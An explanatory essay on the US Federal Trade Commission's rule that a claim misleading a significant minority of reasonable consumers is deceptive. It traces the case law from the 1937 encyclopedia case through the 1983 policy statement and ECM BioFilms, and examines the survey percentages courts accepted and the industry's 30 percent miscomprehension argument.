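# Deception by claims that mislead a significant minority of reasonable readers

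## The rule and the words it uses

In United States consumer protection law, a seller can deceive people with a statement that most of them understand correctly. For example, a materials scientist understands "biodegradable" on a plastic bag to mean that bacteria or fungi can break the plastic down, at a speed that depends on where the bag ends up. One shopper expects the bag to disappear within a year of being thrown in the trash, and another expects it to take five years. If the bag takes centuries to decay in a landfill, the label is true in the scientist's sense but misleads both shoppers.

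The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices advertising, fought a case over the word "biodegradable." ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it said made plastic biodegrade faster, and manufacturers put the word on grocery bags, trash bags and shampoo bottles made with it. The Commission found that the unqualified word led shoppers to expect the plastic to break down completely in a landfill within five years, which it did not do. ECM replied that the word meant only that the plastic was "intrinsically" biodegradable, with no time limit. In *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Stranch (2017), writing for a federal appeals court, sided with the Commission.

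Lawyers use "claim" to mean a factual message that a reader takes from a text, whether the text states it or only suggests it. A reading is one meaning that some readers take from a text. "Biodegradable" on a bag has at least three readings, and the dispute with ECM was about whether a false reading could count against the seller when a true one was also available.

### Section 5 and the three elements of deception

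Congress created the FTC in 1914. It is led by commissioners, whom a president may now dismiss without cause after a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful, and Section 12 covers false advertisements for food, drugs, devices and cosmetics. The Section 5 prohibition is broad enough that in 2026 the FTC proposed applying it to what AI companies lead consumers to expect of their systems.

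A case can take years. The agency filed an administrative complaint against ECM in October 2013. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, held a three-week trial in 2014, the commissioners reviewed the judge's decision in 2015, and the appeals court ruled in 2017. What an advertisement conveys is a question of fact, and a court must accept the Commission's answer if substantial evidence supports it, even if that evidence falls short of showing that the answer is more likely right than wrong. The Commission's own understanding of deception therefore matters a great deal.

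For decades that understanding was spread across individual decisions. On October 14, 1983, the FTC (1983) brought them together in a policy statement, a letter from its chairman, James C. Miller III, to Representative John Dingell, whose committee had asked how the agency enforced the law. Two commissioners dissented. The letter states enforcement policy and does not have the force of a statute, but judges use it as a working definition of deception, and Stranch quoted one of its footnotes for the point that decided much of the ECM case.

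Under the policy, deception has three elements. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The Commission judges that likelihood from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does regarding the product.

The list includes omissions because buyers can form beliefs from what a seller leaves unsaid. In a 1975 case against a car dealer, the Commission reasoned that some buyers of a late-model used car at close to list price would assume, unless the dealer told them otherwise, that nothing in its earlier use had substantially reduced its value. But the Commission allows an advertisement to leave out facts that buyers would have liked to know, as long as the omission does not make the rest misleading.

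The materiality requirement excludes trivial errors. The FTC presumes that all express claims are material, on the theory that a business would not pay to say something buyers did not care about. It also presumes that implied claims are material if the seller meant to make them, and that claims are material if they significantly involve health, safety, or central features of a product such as its purpose and cost. A seller can rebut the presumption with evidence that buyers did not care. Where no presumption applies, the FTC can use a reliable consumer survey, credible testimony, or a higher price than that of a comparable product without the advertised feature as evidence of materiality. A claim can be material even if an expert would think the buyers' preference silly. It can also be material if it affects conduct other than a purchase. For example, the FTC once brought a complaint against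 Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter.

In a footnote to the materiality section, the Commission noted that the presumption of materiality does not cover every implied claim, and it promised special caution in checking materiality where the presumption is absent. A minority reading is usually an implied claim, so proving materiality is often a real hurdle. ECM did not test this. The company conceded that a five-year promise, if the word "biodegradable" made one, was false and material to its customers, so the court had to decide only what the word meant.

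### Express claims, implied claims and the net impression

ECM made both express and implied claims. It advertised on its website and in its marketing materials that its plastic would "fully biodegrade" in a landfill within nine months to five years. This claim was express, so the Commission could tell what it meant from the words alone. All the experts in the case agreed that it was untrue, and ECM did not contest the point on appeal. The word "biodegradable" by itself gives no time period, so any promise about time had to be implied.

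Implied claims vary in strength. According to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation*, an account of how the agency's lawyers prove their cases, some are practically synonymous with an express statement, others say one thing and strongly suggest another, and the weakest are phrases that relatively few consumers would take to carry the message at all. The lawyers usually establish an implied claim by analyzing the advertisement, and turn to surveys and expert witnesses when the advertisement alone does not make its meaning clear. So in most cases the commissioners or a judge infer from the advertisement how reasonable people would take it, without counting how many readers do.

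The Commission and the courts look for the "net impression", the message that the advertisement conveys as a whole. In 1963 a court described the task as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", and the Commission adopted the phrase in 1983. The Commission gives the example of the mouthwash Listerine, whose label placed the sentence "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. It concluded that the two statements together conveyed to buyers that Listerine could cure, prevent or relieve colds because it killed germs. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, it found that the advertisements conveyed that science had proven the product's superiority, although they generally did not contain the word "established", which the complaint used.

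A literally true claim can also fail this test. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012) give the example of a rug labeled "50% more recycled content than before" after its maker increased the recycled fiber from 2 percent to 3 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the label likely gives the false impression that the maker has added a significant amount of recycled fiber.

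Fine print often does not correct a misleading headline, because the net impression depends on what people actually read. When Litton Industries advertised a survey of service technicians, small type disclosed that the survey covered only "Litton authorized" agencies, and the Commission held that this did not correct the headline. It reached the opposite result for a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text that cleared up the confusion. A seller who uses deception to get a first contact with a buyer may already have broken the law, even if the buyer learns the facts before paying.

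Some statements do not count as claims for this purpose. The Commission generally does not pursue subjective statements about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Whether a phrase is puffery depends on its context. A seller of television antennas argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery, but the Commission disagreed because, among the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase reinforced the suggestion that this antenna outperformed the rest.

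### Several readings of one text

The FTC wrote that a consumer's interpretation can be reasonable without being the only one. When a seller's words convey more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Footnotes 20 to 22 give more detail.

Under note 20, a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers in the relevant class, or particularly sophisticated consumers, do not share it. Later cases rely on the note's next sentence: "A material practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive." Under note 21, the Commission can act on a false secondary message that reasonable consumers take from an advertisement, even if the primary message is accurate. Note 22 only cites two decisions from the 1970s, which the Commission offered as authority for holding sellers liable for the false meaning.

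Suppose that 100 reasonable shoppers look at a bag, and 75 take a true meaning from it and 25 a false one. Under a rule that looked for the best or most common meaning, the seller would be safe. Under the 1983 policy, the 75 do not cancel out the 25, and the only question is whether 25 in 100 is a significant minority. A text's misled share is the fraction of its audience that takes a given false reading from it. Helping the majority understand the text better does not help the seller unless it also shrinks the misled share.

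The reading still has to be reasonable, so the Commission will not hold an advertiser responsible for every odd misunderstanding, such as the belief that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. The Commission gave no formula for telling odd readings from reasonable ones, but it listed questions it would ask: how clear the representation is, how conspicuous any qualification is, how important the omitted information is, whether consumers can find it elsewhere, and how familiar the public is with the product.

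ECM tried to use this limit, arguing that shoppers who expected decay within five years were unreasonable because nothing biodegrades that fast and their idea of the process was unscientific. Stranch answered that scientific validity is not the standard for reasonableness, since ordinary people may understand a technical word differently from scientists. She added that ECM had itself told plastic manufacturers that its product would break down within five years, and that some had believed it enough to print it on their goods. If businesses in the trade accepted the idea, an average shopper could reasonably accept it too. Her answer is persuasive for technical words, but it leaves little for "reasonable" to exclude once a survey shows that many people hold a belief.

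The letter is not entirely consistent about who the reasonable consumer is. In its main text the Commission quoted older decisions that refer to the "average listener", the "typical buyer" and the impression on "the general populace", which all suggest one representative person. It mentioned the significant minority only in note 20. The two can be reconciled if reasonable consumers are a class of people who may differ, and Stranch applied the rule that way when she considered whether at least a significant minority of them would take the word to make the five-year promise.

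The FTC instructs marketers to identify every claim that an advertisement reasonably conveys, and to make sure that all reasonable interpretations are truthful and supported before the advertisement runs. For example, "20% more recycled content" on bathroom tiles could mean more than in the seller's previous tiles or more than in competitors' tiles. The seller needs evidence for both comparisons unless the advertisement specifies one. The FTC advises against using "eco-friendly" without a qualification, because the term suggests so many benefits that hardly any seller could substantiate them all.

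In an example from the same guides, a marketer calls its trash bags "degradable" because the plastic decomposed in soil tests. The Commission considers the claim deceptive because trash bags normally go to landfills or incinerators, where they will not degrade within a year. But the guides are advice, and the agency has to prove deception in each case. In the ECM proceedings, the administrative law judge found that the agency's lawyers had not proved a promise of degradation within one year, and the commissioners then based their decision on a five-year period.

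### Intended readings and particular audiences

The Commission presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. A seller who meant to mislead will therefore have a hard time arguing that only unreasonable consumers would have been misled. Evidence of intent often comes from business records and marketing plans. It can also help show what an advertisement conveys, and it triggers the presumption that an implied claim is material.

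When a seller aims at a particular group, the Commission asks how the practice affects a reasonable member of that group, so the misled share is a share of that group rather than of the general public. The Commission named children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples, and other groups can qualify depending on the facts of the case. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure, so an advertisement for a cure that the general public would dismiss can be deceptive if the seller directs it at them. The rule can also help the seller, because the Commission judges a prescription drug advertisement addressed to doctors in light of what doctors know, and a sentence that would mislead many patients may be harmless there.

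Intent to deceive is not one of the three elements, though proof of it can be useful, so an honest seller can violate Section 5 by accidentally using a misleading phrase. The FTC also does not have to find anyone the advertisement fooled, because its test is whether a practice is likely to mislead. A money-back guarantee is not a defense, because it does not make up for the time and expense, often considerable, of returning a large purchase and getting a replacement.

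The policy statement also contains no percentage. A "significant minority" is less than half of readers but more than the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The Commission did not set a threshold, the share of misled readers at which a text becomes deceptive, between these limits.

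## 1937 to 1983: from protecting the credulous to counting the misled

The phrase "significant minority of reasonable consumers" dates from 1983. Older case law did not require buyers to be reasonable. Judges wrote that the FTC Act protected gullible people as well as careful ones, and for decades neither they nor the Commission had much reason to ask how many buyers a seller had misled.

### The trusting and the unthinking

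The older standard goes back to *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Education Society* (1937), a case about encyclopedia salesmen. The salesmen told people that the publisher had specially selected them to receive a free set of books, in return for only the use of their names in its advertising. Customers would pay $69.50 for a loose-leaf service that supplemented the books, supposedly reduced from $150 or even $200. In fact, $69.50 was the regular price of the books and the service together.

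The Commission ordered the publisher to stop. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck out the parts of the order about the free books because it doubted that a buyer would be "fatuous enough" to fall for the offer. The U.S. Supreme Court restored them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a statement can be obviously false to trained and experienced people and still deceive others. "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious," he added.

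The victims in the case were not especially gullible. Witnesses from ten states, among them teachers, doctors and college professors, testified about the sales method, and Black concluded that it had worked on its targets. The salesmen's offer had one plain meaning, which was false, so the Court had to decide only how the law treats a lie that some buyers believe and others would see through. Later judges also applied Black's reasoning to claims that buyers understand in different ways.

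At the time, Section 5 prohibited only "unfair methods of competition". Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, and cases about medicines and cosmetics soon reached the courts. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) describes *Aronberg v. FTC* (1942), which judges have often quoted. The seller advertised products such as Triple-X Compound and Perio Pills as effective, harmless remedies for menstrual pain. The advertisements did not mention that the products contained drugs in quantities that could endanger health. The FTC also objected that the products only reduced pain and were not remedies. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the Commission's order and wrote that the law protects "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous".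 It said that such people buy on general impressions and do not stop to analyze an advertisement.

The Second Circuit went further in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), a dispute over the word "rejuvenescence". The company had sold about $1 million worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream", a make-up foundation, and its advertisements promised skin with the "petal-like quality and texture of youth". Two doctors testified that nothing known to medicine could rejuvenate skin. They had not examined the cream, because the company kept its formula secret, and the court counted that secrecy against the company.

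The company argued that "Rejuvenescence" was a boastful, fanciful trademark and that no straight-thinking person could believe the cream would make anyone young again. Judge Clark rejected this argument, writing that wise and worldly people might see through the name but that many others, like Ponce de Leon, were still looking for the fountain of youth. He ruled that the Commission could insist on advertisements so clear that even fools would not be misled.

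The evidence about buyers was thin. No customer testified, and Clark held that none had to, since the Commission needed to show only that the advertising had the capacity to deceive. He relied for the meaning of the word on the dictionary and on one dermatologist, who said that he and, as far as he knew, his female patients took it to mean the restoration of youth. The dermatologist thought that the average woman, after hearing so much about vitamins and hormones, might take the cream for a modern miracle. Although Clark invoked the credulous multitude, the dermatologist's testimony was about an average customer. If the dermatologist was right, the company would probably have lost under the 1983 rule too.

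Some judges applied the standard reluctantly. When the Book-of-the-Month Club challenged an FTC order, Judge Frank wrote in the Second Circuit's *Book-Of-The-Month Club, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953) that the Supreme Court's encyclopedia ruling required the court to let the order stand. He recalled that his court's own opinion in the encyclopedia case, which the Supreme Court had reversed, had warned the Commission against "pedantic scrupulosity".

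The "ignorant" buyer in these opinions was often someone who did not know a trade. In 1959, in *Harsam Distributors Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Second Circuit considered a product labeled "Perfume Essence - Compounded in France". People in the perfume business might have understood that only the essence came from France, but the average purchaser would not know the difference between an essence and a perfume. The court accepted the Commission's finding that the label represented the whole product as imported. In support, it quoted the sentence about the ignorant and the credulous, although the buyers it described were ordinary people. Like ECM's "biodegradable", the label was true as specialists would read it but false as nearly everyone else would.

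### The invisible swimming aid

In 1963 the Commission put a limit on the principle. Heinz Kirchner, who did business in Pasadena, California, sold a swimming aid called Swim-Ezy by mail order. The swimmer wrapped its flat rubber bladder around the hips under a bathing suit, inflated it through a plastic tube, usually after getting into the water, and tucked the tube out of sight. In magazine advertisements, Kirchner claimed that the device was "worn INVISIBLE" under the suit, made anyone unsinkable, and made poor swimmers look like champions.

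A hearing examiner, the official who first heard the case, found all three promises deceptive. He reasoned that the device was not "invisible" because anyone could see the outline of the inflated bladder when the swimmer was afloat. Kirchner appealed to the commissioners, and Commissioner Elman wrote their opinion (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1963). Elman agreed that the device was not literally invisible and that the claim would be false to anyone who took it literally, but he thought few prospective buyers would. He wrote that the principle of *Charles of the Ritz* loses its validity if the Commission applies it uncritically or pushes it to an absurd extreme.

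The Danish pastry example that the Commission repeated in 1983 comes from this opinion. Elman reasoned that an American baker who uses the name does not deceive anyone in the legal sense, and concluded that a representation does not become deceptive merely because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the people it addresses will unreasonably misunderstand it.

That sentence requires both that the reading be unreasonable and that the people who hold it be few and untypical. The pastry example meets both conditions. Elman did not say what the Commission should do when only one is met, for instance when a large share of buyers holds a belief that experts consider silly.

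The pastry argument also settled only half the charge. Elman thought most buyers would take "invisible" to mean that nobody would notice the device, which mattered to people embarrassed that they could not swim. The Commission still had to decide whether that was true. The only direct test came from a swimming instructor who had two of his students put on the device and inflate it in the water, and who thought they looked bulgy and distended. Elman doubted that this reflected normal swimming and found the rest of the evidence inconclusive. He dismissed the charge because the literal reading was far-fetched and the FTC's lawyers had not proved the ordinary reading false.

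He lost on the claim "unsinkable". The swimming instructors explained that some people float easily and others sink even with their lungs full of air. When a person who sinks wears a bladder around the hips, the hips may rise while the face goes under water. Elman also found that the promise that Swim-Ezy would make buyers perform like champions could mislead them, even if most of them discounted it. They might not expect to become experts but could still conclude that they could safely swim as far from shore as an expert.

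The Ninth Circuit's *Heinz W. Kirchner v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964) upheld the order. Judge Madden wrote that even if the evidence showed only that some users would sink, Kirchner could not advertise to everyone that the device would make them unsinkable, because the consequences for those users might be tragic. The claim was false for those users even though they had not misread it, and Madden did not accept its being true for most users as a defense.

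Danger mattered a great deal to the outcome. The commissioners let Kirchner keep promising that users would "look like" champions, which they considered harmless puffery as long as he did not promise that users would perform like champions. Commissioner Anderson dissented on this point because he thought the law should also protect buyers who act out of vanity.

Elman's opinion already contained the exception for advertising aimed at specially susceptible people. The Commission applied it the following year against Ideal Toy, adopting a hearing examiner's conclusion that false advertising aimed at children exploits people too young and inexperienced to expect exaggeration. The Commission had no survey in the Kirchner case, so Elman was estimating when he called the misled segment "insignificant."

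### How percentages entered the cases

Such estimates were normal. Preston and a colleague examined 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973 and found that in 87.2 percent of them the record contained no tangible evidence of deception beyond the advertisements themselves. The remaining 430 or so cases had other evidence, but often not a survey.

The commissioners did not always trust their own impression of what buyers would think. In a 1976 case about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska, they dismissed a charge that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand. Looking at the goods was not enough to show this, and the FTC's lawyers had offered no evidence of what buyers believed.

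The surveys that did exist measured quite different things. Most of what follows comes from the record Preston and Richards assembled in 1986. They were answering a trade association, the American Association of Advertising Agencies, which said in 1980 that the FTC had treated misunderstanding by 5 to 10 percent of people as deception. Preston was not neutral, since he had often worked for the FTC as a consultant and expert witness. But the opinions are public, and Preston and Richards conceded some low figures that weakened their case.

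The lowest figure accepted was 9 percent, in the case of Rhodes Pharmacal, which sold an aspirin-based product called Imdrin as a treatment for arthritis and similar conditions. In a survey, 9 percent of the people interviewed took from the advertising a meaning that the FTC alleged was false. In 1952 the Commission called this number sufficient by itself, but added that a better research method would have found more. On appeal, the company pointed out that the other 91 percent had not taken that meaning. The Seventh Circuit did not respond to this argument. In *Rhodes Pharmacal Co* (1953), it reviewed an order that barred the company from advertising Imdrin as an adequate, effective or reliable treatment for any arthritic or rheumatic condition, and found substantial evidence for the Commission's findings as a whole.

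Elliot Knitwear, which the Commission and the courts considered several times between 1957 and 1961, concerned whether people would think that a "Cashmora" sweater contained cashmere. When interviewers showed people the sweater and asked what they thought of it, 12 percent volunteered that it contained cashmere. The figure was 15 percent when interviewers asked whether people would be interested in buying it, and 22 percent when they asked what it was made of. The share nearly doubled when the question pointed to the material, even though the label was the same.

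Preston and Richards think even 22 percent was probably too low. The label included the words "No cashmere" in smaller print, which the company had added only after the FTC complained, and some people may not have looked at the label.

The watch company Benrus put price tickets on its watches. According to the FTC, the tickets falsely appeared to show the usual retail price. Benrus's survey found that 14 percent of people thought watch prices in general did not vary from shop to shop. In 1964 the Commission concluded that a substantial segment of the public would be deceived, and added that those 14 percent deserved protection even if the other 86 percent were safe. The Eighth Circuit agreed. But the survey did not ask what the tickets conveyed, so 14 percent is at best an indirect estimate of the share of people misled.

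The 5 percent figure in *A.A. Friedman* (1968) has a more serious form of the same problem. The FTC objected to an advertisement that falsely implied that buying on credit cost no more than paying cash. Without showing people the advertisement, interviewers asked whether they would expect to pay more for a purchase on credit, and 95 percent said yes. The 5 percent who said no would probably have believed the advertisement, but the survey did not test whether the other 95 percent would have believed it too. If the advertisement had persuaded only one in five of them, the misled share would have been 24 percent.

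The Commission understood this, and wrote that the advertisement was capable of deceiving far more than 5 percent. It never said that 5 percent was enough. Preston and Richards reject the case as a precedent for that reason. They count *Benrus* as valid without raising the same objection, although by their own description its survey also asked about general beliefs.

The best documented figure comes from the Sixth Circuit's *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973). From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and told buyers that they got a safe tire no matter how much they paid. The Commission took this to mean that the tires were free of defects and safe in all conditions of use. Firestone conceded that no manufacturing method could guarantee that every tire was defect-free, but argued that the average buyer understood the slogan to mean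 that the company had done everything humanly and technically possible.

Firestone supported this with a survey of a scientifically selected sample of tire buyers, most of whom did not think the advertisement guaranteed absolute safety. But 15.3 percent chose an answer that combined two false readings: that every Firestone tire was absolutely safe regardless of how the driver used it, its pressure or the car's load, and that every tire would be free of defects.

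Judge Edwards wrote that the court found it hard to overturn the Commission's finding if the advertisement had misled "15% (or 10%)" of the buying public. This is the closest any court in these cases came to naming a threshold, but it is weak authority for one. The 10 percent figure did not come from the survey, and Edwards gave no reason for choosing it. He was also explaining why the court would defer to the commissioners, who had already inferred the advertisement's meaning from its wording. He wrote that the court might have examined their inferences in considerably more detail if the advertisement had misled no one.

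The table also includes shares that the Commission rejected as too small.

| Case | What the share measures | Share | What the Commission or court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes Pharmacal (1952) | People who took an allegedly false meaning from advertising for Imdrin | 9% | The Commission called it sufficient by itself |
| Elliot Knitwear (1957 to 1961) | People who said that a "Cashmora" sweater contained cashmere, by question | 12%, 15%, 22% | An appeals court sent the case back in 1959, and the Commission ruled again in 1961 |
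| Benrus (1964) | People who thought that watch prices did not vary | 14% | The Commission called it a substantial segment of the public |
| A.A. Friedman (1968) | People who did not expect credit to cost more than cash, without seeing the advertisement | 5% | The Commission said that the advertisement could deceive many more |
| Firestone (1972, 1973) | Tire buyers who took "The Safe Tire" as an absolute promise | 15.3% | The Commission found deception, and the court upheld the finding |
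| Firestone (1972) | People who saw another alleged meaning | 1.4% | The Commission rejected the allegation |
| Coca-Cola (1973) | People who saw a claim that Hi-C fruit drink was equivalent to orange juice | 1 person in 13,000 | The Commission dismissed the case |
| Bristol-Myers, Dry Ban (1975) | People who took "clear" and "clean" to mean that the antiperspirant left no visible residue | 2% to 4% | The Commission called it "patently insubstantial" |
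| Bristol-Myers, Dry Ban (1975) | People who understood the antiperspirant to be "dry" | 14% to 33% | The Commission called it a substantial number, but dismissed the case |

The table has no figures between 5 and 9 percent, but that gap does not establish a threshold. The 5 percent does not measure how many people the advertisement misled, and the Commission called the Dry Ban share insubstantial "in this context", which included a product whose failure might at worst leave a mark on a shirt. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the commissioners would have tolerated 4 percent in a case about an unsafe tire.

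The Dry Ban case also shows that a large enough share of people taking a claim from an advertisement did not by itself decide a case. In a 1979 case, between 19 and 76 percent of the people in several tests took the disputed message from an advertisement that said everybody needs milk. The Commission found that the advertisers had made the claim but had not broken the law.

After the early cases, findings of deception usually rested on higher shares of misled consumers. In a 1974 case against Sun Oil, the shares were between 62 and 65 percent. In a 1977 case about a denture adhesive, between 39 and 75 percent of viewers took the advertising to mean that the product would let them eat difficult foods. Preston himself supplied the figure in a case about Ford's fuel economy advertising, where 42 percent thought they might get the advertised mileage. The lowest shares in the later cases were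 around 17 percent, for the claim that the painkiller Anacin relieves tension.

This rise may have little to do with a stricter standard. The FTC's lawyers could have chosen clearer cases, or surveys could have become better at finding people an advertisement had misled. The Commission thought a better method would have found more of them in 1952.

### The 1983 majority and its dissenters

Until 1983 the Commission asked whether a claim had the capacity to deceive a "substantial number" of consumers. In July 1982 Chairman Miller proposed that Congress add a definition of deception to Section 5. Commissioner George Douglas supported the idea, but three commissioners, including Patricia Bailey and Michael Pertschuk, considered it unnecessary. Congress had not acted by October 1983, when the majority sent its policy letter over dissents by Bailey and Pertschuk. The letter changed the test from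 a substantial number of consumers to a significant minority of reasonable ones.

In its 1984 decision in *Cliffdale Associates*, the majority wrote that some consumers can misunderstand virtually any representation, including a true one, and that an honest statement should not be legally deceptive merely because a few people misunderstand it. It also rejected the old "capacity or tendency to deceive" wording as circular, and asked instead whether a claim was likely to mislead.

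The majority also argued in the letter that a seller who lies about a cheap product will lose repeat customers if people buy it often and can easily judge it for themselves. The Commission would therefore look closely at such a case before bringing a complaint.

The majority said that it was only summarizing past decisions, which was largely right for recent ones. Apart from *Kirchner*, the decisions it cited as examples of the reasonable consumer standard date from 1973 to 1983, and several use phrases such as "consumers may reasonably believe". But in 1944 the Second Circuit had rejected the defense that no straight-thinking person would believe a claim, and the new wording gave sellers a version of that defense. The footnote on the significant minority cites only *Kirchner*, which does not use the phrase. Elman had written that misleading an insignificant segment is not enough, and the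 majority concluded from this that misleading a significant one is enough.

In February 1984, Bailey and Pertschuk sent Dingell an analysis making the case for the older standard. They wrote that the Commission had never fixed a minimum percentage, and that the share it required depended on the nature of the claim and the consequences of the deception. In general, they said, 20 or 25 percent could count as substantial, but a smaller share might be enough if the deception could cause physical injury or a large financial loss.

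Preston and Richards connect this position to a long line of decisions in which judges said the FTC Act replaced *caveat emptor*, the rule that the buyer must beware. On that view, the law exists to protect inexperienced buyers from experienced sellers, so it makes little sense to withdraw protection from the buyers who are easiest to fool.

The dissenters' figure is surprisingly high for people defending the stricter tradition, since it exceeds the 9 percent in *Rhodes*, the 14 percent in *Benrus* and the 15.3 percent in *Firestone*. Their exception for physical injury would cover a tire, and arguably a medicine that might lead someone to put off proper treatment, but it is harder to see how it would cover the price ticket on a watch. Preston and Richards concluded that nobody on the Commission in the 1980s wanted to endorse the early figures. The two sides were therefore closer on numbers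 than on principle, although the majority never mentioned a number.

They disagreed more about who should bear the consequences of a misunderstanding. The dissenters wanted the seller to bear them once enough buyers were misled, and required fewer misled buyers as the harm grew. This fits the record well, since the Commission had been strict with Swim-Ezy and Firestone because lives were at stake. But a seller can't easily tell in advance what number will apply. The majority would excuse the seller if the buyers' reading was unreasonable, which is also hard to predict. It took harm into account too, and in its letter it quoted the Commission's *Firestone* opinion, which requires "scrupulous accuracy" in claims about safety.

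Adding the word "reasonable" could, in theory, considerably change the share of people counted as misled. Suppose 100 people read a label and 12 take a false meaning from it. Under the older standard, 12 percent are misled. If the Commission judged 8 of those 12 unreasonable and excluded them, 4 of the remaining 92 would be misled, or a little over 4 percent.

In practice, a survey can't separate reasonable people from unreasonable ones, because it records only their answers. The Commission has to decide whether the interpretation itself is reasonable. If it finds that it is, all 12 people who held it count, and if not, none do. Preston and Richards expected the process of measuring deceptiveness to stay the same under the new standard, but a seller can now argue that an interpretation is unreasonable before anyone argues about how many people held it.

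The new majority applied its test in *Cliffdale* and reprinted the 1983 letter as an appendix to the decision. As of 1986, the Commission had not explicitly rejected the 9 percent figure from *Rhodes*. The majority had even cited the appeals court's *Rhodes* decision in the letter as authority for holding sellers responsible for a false secondary message.

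## The 1980s: the argument that every message is misunderstood by some

In 1984 the Commission's majority wrote that some consumers can misunderstand virtually any representation. Research funded by the advertising industry had already estimated how common such misunderstanding was. The money came from the educational foundation of the trade association that accused the FTC of treating misunderstanding by 5 to 10 percent of consumers as deception. In its call for research on how people misunderstand advertising, the foundation complained that regulators took "fairly modest levels of consumer misperception" as evidence against an advertisement, although some misperception may be unavoidable in mass communication. Jacob Jacoby, a consumer researcher, won the funding. He, Wayne Hoyer and D. A. Sheluga published the results in 1980 as *Miscomprehension of Televised Communications*.

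### The 30 percent figure

The researchers recruited 225 people at each of twelve shopping malls, 2,700 in all, and showed each person two thirty-second television excerpts. The sixty excerpts included 25 commercials, 13 noncommercial advertisements, and 22 pieces of speeches, editorials, entertainment and information programs. For each excerpt, the viewer marked six written statements true or false according to what the excerpt had stated or implied. Two statements were accurate and four were not. Half concerned facts the excerpt stated outright, and half concerned inferences a viewer might draw. Viewers got 30 percent of the answers wrong.

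Jacoby and Hoyer (1987) followed with a study of magazines, *The comprehension and miscomprehension of print communications*. According to Beales (2014), in *The FTC at 100*, the two studies found miscomprehension of 20 to 30 percent, which puts print nearer the lower end. Neither study found a significant difference between advertisements and editorial material of about the same length. This mattered to the sponsors because it suggested that advertisers were no more confusing than journalists.

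Jacoby and his colleagues concluded that some miscomprehension may reflect "a natural error rate" for everything on television, and that it would be unreasonable to judge advertising against a standard of zero. They did not say how the FTC should use their figure. Preston and Richards thought the industry meant to use it as a defense, and they worked out the consequences. If 30 percent of people misunderstand any message, an advertiser would be responsible only for misunderstanding above that rate. An advertisement that 40 percent of people misread would be treated as deceiving only 10 percent. The 15.3 percent in the Firestone case would not count as deception, because it is only half the normal error rate.

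On this view the FTC would have lost much of its evidence. In its 1984 case against Thompson Medical, the maker of a pain-relief cream called Aspercreme that contained no aspirin, the Commission cited shares between 17 and 38 percent. Subtracting 30 percentage points would reduce the highest share to 8 percent and eliminate most of the others. The advertiser in the 40 percent example would still have to persuade the Commission to use a higher threshold, because the remaining 10 percent is more than the 9 percent that the Commission accepted in *Rhodes*.

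One problem with this argument is that 30 percent is the share of answers that were wrong, not the share of viewers who were misled. If errors fell at random, about 88 percent of viewers would get at least one of six statements wrong, but far fewer would make any particular mistake. Some of the errors were also not the kind of false belief that concerns the FTC. For example, a viewer could fail to recognize an accurate statement about a commercial without having taken anything false from the commercial.

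True-or-false questions add errors. If viewers remembered enough to answer 40 percent of the statements correctly and guessed at the rest, they would get half of the remaining 60 percent wrong. That is 30 percent of all the statements, even if they had taken no false message from the television. People who tend to agree with any statement an interviewer gives them would do worse, since four of the six statements were false.

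Researchers soon raised technical objections to the figure. Preston and Richards list three articles from 1982 and 1983, including one by Mizerski whose title calls the findings "measurement bound". *Further Comments on the Miscomprehension of Televised Advertisements* (Gates, 1986) compared true-or-false with multiple-choice questions, because studies with different measures had reported different rates.

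The FTC's cases also make a fixed floor of 30 percent implausible. In the Firestone and Hi-C surveys, almost no respondents took certain alleged meanings from the ads. Those surveys asked different questions from Jacoby's, which may explain part of the gap. But if the rate depends so heavily on the question, nobody can subtract a rate found with one questionnaire from the results of another.

The argument was still being made in 2014, when Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that a "significant minority" has to be larger than the 20 to 30 percent who are likely to misunderstand any message. He described the studies as showing that this share of the audience misunderstood some aspect of what it saw, but in the television study, at least, the figure was the share of answers that were wrong.

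### Misreading the message and being wrong about the product

Preston and Richards replied, more basically, that Jacoby had measured the wrong thing. Miscomprehension is a mismatch between what a reader takes from a message and what the message says or logically implies. Deceptiveness is a mismatch between what the reader takes from the message and the facts about the product, so either can occur without the other.

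They laid out five combinations in a table. The version below adds an example, in which the product is blue.

| | The advertisement says | The reader takes it to say | Miscomprehension | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blue | Blue | No | No |
| B | Blue | Green | Yes | Yes |
| C | Green | Green | No | Yes |
| D | Green | Red | Yes | Yes |
| E | Green | Blue | Yes | No |

In row C the seller has lied and the reader has understood the lie, so a perfect score on Jacoby's test would be no defense for the seller. In row E the reader misreads a false advertisement and happens to end up believing the truth. The FTC ignores such cases in practice. The Jacoby team assumed that each advertisement described its product correctly, so their research covered only rows A and B. In those rows, miscomprehension and deceptiveness are either both present or both absent, which may be why the researchers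 thought they were so closely related.

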